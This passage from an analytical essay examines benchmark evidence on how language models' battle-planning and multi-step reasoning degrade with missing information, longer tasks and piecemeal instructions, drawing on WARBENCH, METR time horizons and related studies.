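WARBENCH scores only finished plans. Li and colleagues infer a collapse in a model's reasoning from lower scores and from reading the plans. The drop in Claude's score between 40 and 60 percent missing information therefore shows that its plans got worse, but not which part of its reasoning failed.

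### "Collapse" with complete information

Li and colleagues also write of "cognitive collapse" in scenarios where nothing is missing but one side is much stronger:

| Advantage of the stronger side | Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2:1 | 32 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 2:1 to 3:1 | 33 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| More than 3:1 | 71 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

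The scores look more like a steady decline than a collapse. Claude's score drops by 0.07 and then by 0.12, DeepSeek's drops by 0.13 and then by 0.15, and Phi-3's drops more the first time than the second. The last group has no upper limit and could include battles at ten to one, so the second drop may cover a much bigger change in difficulty than the first.

Each row also contains different battles. The lopsided battles may more often be insurgencies or mountain fights, where scores were also lower. The test with missing information is better here because it uses the same 136 scenarios every time.

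Li and colleagues report that in lopsided battles models often withdrew too early or ordered attacks when they were too outnumbered to win. They don't count how many plans included either error. Some of the withdrawals may have been sensible, since a force outnumbered three to one often has good reason to leave.

### How small errors multiply

Suppose a crossing plan has 20 steps that must all be right, and the model gets each one right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole plan is right with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. If poor information lowers the accuracy of each step to 93 percent, the probability that the whole plan is right falls to 0.93²⁰, or 23 percent. A 5-point drop on a test of single steps would therefore correspond to a drop of more than 40 points on a test of whole plans.

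Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level. With per-step accuracy *p* and success rate *s*, the length is approximately

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.93 has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 10 steps. At 0.98 the task can be 34 steps long, and at 0.99 it can be 69. When accuracy is already high, an improvement that looks trivial in a test of single steps can double the length of task a model can finish.

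In WARBENCH, a plan with one bad step still earns points for its other parts, so the score doesn't multiply errors in this way. A small, uniform drop in step accuracy should therefore lower the score by a similarly small amount. Compounding could help explain Claude's drop from 0.74 to 0.52 only if one early mistake spoiled several parts of the plan, or if the judges marked down the whole plan for it. The published scores don't show whether either happened.

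### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) argues that models that reason explicitly only appear to think, because they eventually fail as a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues disagree and attribute the failures to mistakes in carrying out a correct plan, since the models followed that plan for many steps before going wrong.

The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles in the dispute, shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *d* discs takes at least 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. A model that makes every move correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and never gets any worse at it, would produce these results:

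| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This looks like a breakdown at around nine or ten discs when plotted against the number of discs. But a model that really couldn't plan for more than nine discs might produce a similar curve, so the curve alone can't show whether the model has reached a planning limit.

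Sinha and colleagues therefore tested execution without planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one or more of these words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The prompt supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so any mistakes were in execution.

With one word per turn and no explicit reasoning, all but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no errors. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50 percent until turn 69, so the models' accuracy must have fallen as the turns went on.

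When models had to answer a whole list of words at once, even very large ones managed no more than six without explicit reasoning. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words at an accuracy of at least 80 percent, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, per-step accuracies of about 99.99 percent for GPT-5 and 99.81 percent for Gemini would produce that 18-fold gap.

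Newer models have replaced all the models tested, and adding numbers has little in common with fighting a battle. The experiment shows that a model can fail a long task even when it has the knowledge and the plan it needs, but not that every failure on a hard task has the same explanation.

### Repeated errors, repaired errors and shared facts

The compounding formula assumes that each step is equally likely to go wrong, whatever happened before. Sinha and colleagues tested this by rewriting the record of a model's earlier answers. The model made more mistakes at turn 100 when they filled the record with errors than when the record was flawless, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models performed well with a long, correct record, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

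Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake, because the record contains no errors until then, but it affects how many mistakes follow. That number matters a lot in a campaign where a staff could recover from one bad order but not from six, and little in a test where a single error means failure.

Qwen3 models with explicit reasoning did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without explicit reasoning, removing the old answers from the prompt also helped, but asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. A headquarters that has a model revise its plan every hour might therefore do better to give the model the latest reports and the orders in force, without its old analysis.

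Models can also repair errors, and several steps can depend on the same fact. Both raise the chance that a 20-step plan is entirely right when each step is right 93 percent of the time:

| How errors behave | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| Each step fails independently | 23% |
| As above, but the model finds and fixes half its errors | 49% |
| All steps depend on one fact, which is right 93% of the time | 93% |

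The last row resembles fog of war more than the first does. If every step assumes that the south bridge is intact, the steps are right or wrong together. Most plans are then sound, but the bad ones are wrong at every step, and checking the steps against each other won't reveal the error because they are consistent.

### Checking each step in a game

Games make reasoning steps easier to check because software can work out the right answers. In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) had 17 models play eight games, including Othello, Connect4 and Texas hold'em. Each pair of models played each game 20 times. Before every move, the model had to answer two or three smaller questions, and a program checked the answers.

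In Surround, for example, each player steers a growing line and tries not to hit a wall or either line. The model had to say what was in the four squares around it, list its available moves, and decide whether each one led to a path with at least ten free squares. A model that misreads its surroundings fails the first question, while one that reads them correctly but still moves into a dead end fails the last.

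The outcome score is the average over all matches, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A model with 12 wins, 3 draws and 5 losses gets 7/20 = 0.35. The step score is the average result on the smaller questions, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o, an older model, had a step score of only 0.52. Lin and colleagues found that step scores predicted outcomes well, which suggests that they picked questions that matter.

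Lin and colleagues also gave the models expert strategy and told them which questions to answer. A player who wins in a different way may score badly on steps it didn't need. For models trained to reason, they loosened the instructions because a fixed sequence of steps could limit them.

The method would suit the parts of a battle plan that a program can check, such as travel times, ammunition, the range of a gun and whether two orders send the same company to different places. A program can't check whether a frightened enemy will run, so a planner's most important assumptions may be the hardest to score.

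### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to how reports reach a headquarters. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, they split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The tasks covered coding, database queries, software commands, school maths, table captions and summaries.

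In one of the maths problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The answer seems to be three hours until the last piece of information, which is that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. He therefore gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has already answered "three" has to give up a solution that was reasonable given the earlier information.

By the last turn, the model has received everything in the original instruction, and all of it is true. An ideal planner's score would not drop, so the whole drop is reasoning loss. This test therefore isolates reasoning loss better than WARBENCH's deletions do. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper that the scoring even favours the piecemeal version, because the model is scored on its best attempt in the conversation.

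Even so, the 15 models lost an average of 39 percent of their performance. When Laban and colleagues listed the same pieces in one prompt, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem.

Each task was run ten times to measure both how well a model can perform and how consistently it does so. *Aptitude* is the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, which is close to a model's best. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16 percent but more than doubled unreliability. Most models could still solve the problem in their best runs, but good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points out of 100.

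Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions and then kept relying on their first answer. The two reasoning models did no better than the others. Repeating all the earlier information at every turn raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, and restating everything once at the end raised it to 76.6. Both scores were well below the 93.0 it got from a single complete prompt.

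### Retests with 2026 models

The models in that study are out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test, the average loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent. Some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. Part of the improvement may come from a different baseline, since The Decoder describes the new loss relative to the list of pieces, while the old one was relative to the original instruction.

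*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) makes the test harder. Its simulated user adds details, corrects earlier ones and moves from one task to a related one, making each kind of change twice. The conversation always ends at the original problem, so the original answer key can still be used for grading.

| Model | Maths, one prompt | Maths, after six changes | Coding, one prompt | Coding, after six changes |
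|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0% | 80.5% | 86% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 82.0% | 86% | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 82.0% | 72% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5% | 79.5% | 84% | 0% |

The zero scores are partly an effect of the rules. The models could use software tools up to 100 times per turn, and Tack and colleagues found that several, including GPT-5.1, reached that limit. Fewer than 4% of those uses ran or changed code, and the rest were spent searching through files. This is still a failure, since an officer who reads files until the deadline has no plan either. But it needs a different remedy from faulty logic, and the two can't be distinguished from a final score. The small changes in coding scores mean little, because GPT-5.5's fall amounts to three problems out of 50.

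The corrections in these conversations resemble a new report that replaces an old one. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) describes a common error in such conversations, where models treat something the user has withdrawn as still in force. A planner that made this error might keep sending supplies to a bridgehead the commander had already abandoned.

Training can help models follow instructions that arrive in pieces. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on such instructions from 44.7 to 71.7 percent by training it with its own answers to full prompts. Every piece in the test was true, so the gain may not carry over to real reports, some of which are false.

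### Task length measured in human time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of its tasks, which are mostly in software, by how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and it has doubled about every 89 days since 2024. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

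The trend is a good reason not to treat last year's failures as permanent. However, METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it has placed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at or beyond that limit.

A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for a battle plan. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent would complete tasks of just under four hours 80 percent of the time, and tasks of about ten minutes 99 percent of the time. Actual models don't follow this rule exactly, but a headquarters should ask for the horizon at the success rate it needs.

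A model with a long time horizon may still handle fog of war poorly. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the model lost more than a third of its WARBENCH score when 60 percent of the sentences were removed from its input. A programming agent can often run its code to find errors, while a planner who trusts a false report about a bridge may not discover the mistake until the tanks arrive.

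### Where DeepSeek's plan goes wrong

A check of individual steps could catch mistakes like those in WARBENCH's sample plan. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the plan for the N'Djamena scenario with complete information, so fog did not cause the mistakes. According to the plan, the dust storm grounds the government's helicopters, yet its radio trick relies on the rebels fearing them. The trick is a false order telling the rebels to pull their guns off the roof, and a tank fires one round to make it more convincing.

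Li and colleagues seem a little too confident that the trick would fail. A deception only needs to convince the enemy, and one of the reference plans in the prompt has the same helicopters flying low-level rocket attacks and lists danger to the hospital as the risk. The real gap is that the plan skips the step of considering what the rebels know about flying in dust, although everything afterwards depends on it.

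Li and colleagues don't mention a plainer problem in the prompt. The rebels' heavy weapons are listed on the fourth to sixth floors, with none on the roof. If the trick worked perfectly, the rebels would move their guns into the building, but the guns are already there and would still overlook the road. The tank also fires its round towards an airport held by neutral troops.

| Step in the plan | What the prompt says | Verdict |
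|---|---|---|
| Using one tank round leaves 17 | The tanks have 18 | Right |
| 150 infantry advance and 250 become snipers | About 400 infantry are available | Adds up, but most are not trained snipers |
| The storm grounds the helicopters | Visibility is below 1.5 km, but a reference plan uses them | Reasonable |
| The rebels will believe the warning | Nothing directly | Needs an argument |
| The order gets the guns off the roof | The guns are on floors four to six | Wrong |

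DeepSeek got the arithmetic right but failed to track the enemy's position. A single score would combine these two results. The table also shows that some steps have no agreed answer. Li and colleagues criticise the plan for requiring soldiers to confirm a hostile act before shooting, which they expect to cause friendly deaths, but the rule exists because some of the rebels are children.

### Planning tools that give different answers

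Researchers have found similar problems in tools closer to those that armies buy. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, a Dakota State University study, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's AIP platform to draft courses of action for a battalion. They trained a model further on manuals and other military documents, then tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals.

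The tool produced workable plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and handled maps and other graphics poorly. Schroder and colleagues recommend caution in using commercial planning tools for this work.

Inconsistency is easy to measure with the method from the conversation study. A battalion could run the same scenario ten times and compare the best and worst plans. It may be useful to know that the plans differ because the evidence is evenly balanced, but if they differ because the model places the enemy on a different hill each time, the danger won't show in the average score.

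Splitting the work among several models also risks carrying early mistakes into the final product. Small Wars Journal describes a chain of planning agents on Palantir's Vantage platform in which the last agent turned the others' work into a briefing without direct access to the original scenario. Such an agent can detect a disagreement between two earlier products, but if they share the same mistake, it can't check them against the scenario.

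### Does explicit reasoning help under fog?

With explicit reasoning, decision quality in WARBENCH rose by an average of 0.02 (range 0.01 to 0.03), and compliance with the law of war rose by 3.8 percentage points. All five models with a reasoning mode improved, so the effect is probably real, though tiny. Li and colleagues attribute it to models noticing legal limits more often, not to better manoeuvres.

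Every scenario in that comparison gave complete information. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Explicit reasoning let models carry the adding task much further, but it didn't prevent performance from dropping when instructions arrived in pieces, and it made some models less willing to abstain. Whether it helps a planner with missing or contradictory reports remains unknown.

Testers could find out by varying the length of the plan and the quality of the information separately. Suppose single steps are right 98 percent of the time with complete reports and 93 percent with degraded ones. Compounding alone then predicts:

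| Steps that must all be right | Complete reports | Degraded reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 70% |
| 10 | 82% | 48% |
| 20 | 67% | 23% |

A model that gets 93 percent of single steps right with degraded reports would complete about 23 percent of 20-step plans if its error rate stayed the same throughout, so a score of 23 percent would not indicate a collapse in reasoning. A score of 5 percent would mean that earlier errors were causing later ones, and a score of 60 percent would mean that the model was correcting its errors or that the steps shared facts. Testers would need to run each case with and without explicit reasoning. They would also need to calculate how often the ideal planner gets a single step right from the same degraded reports, because part of the fall in single-step accuracy from 98 to 93 percent may be unavoidable.
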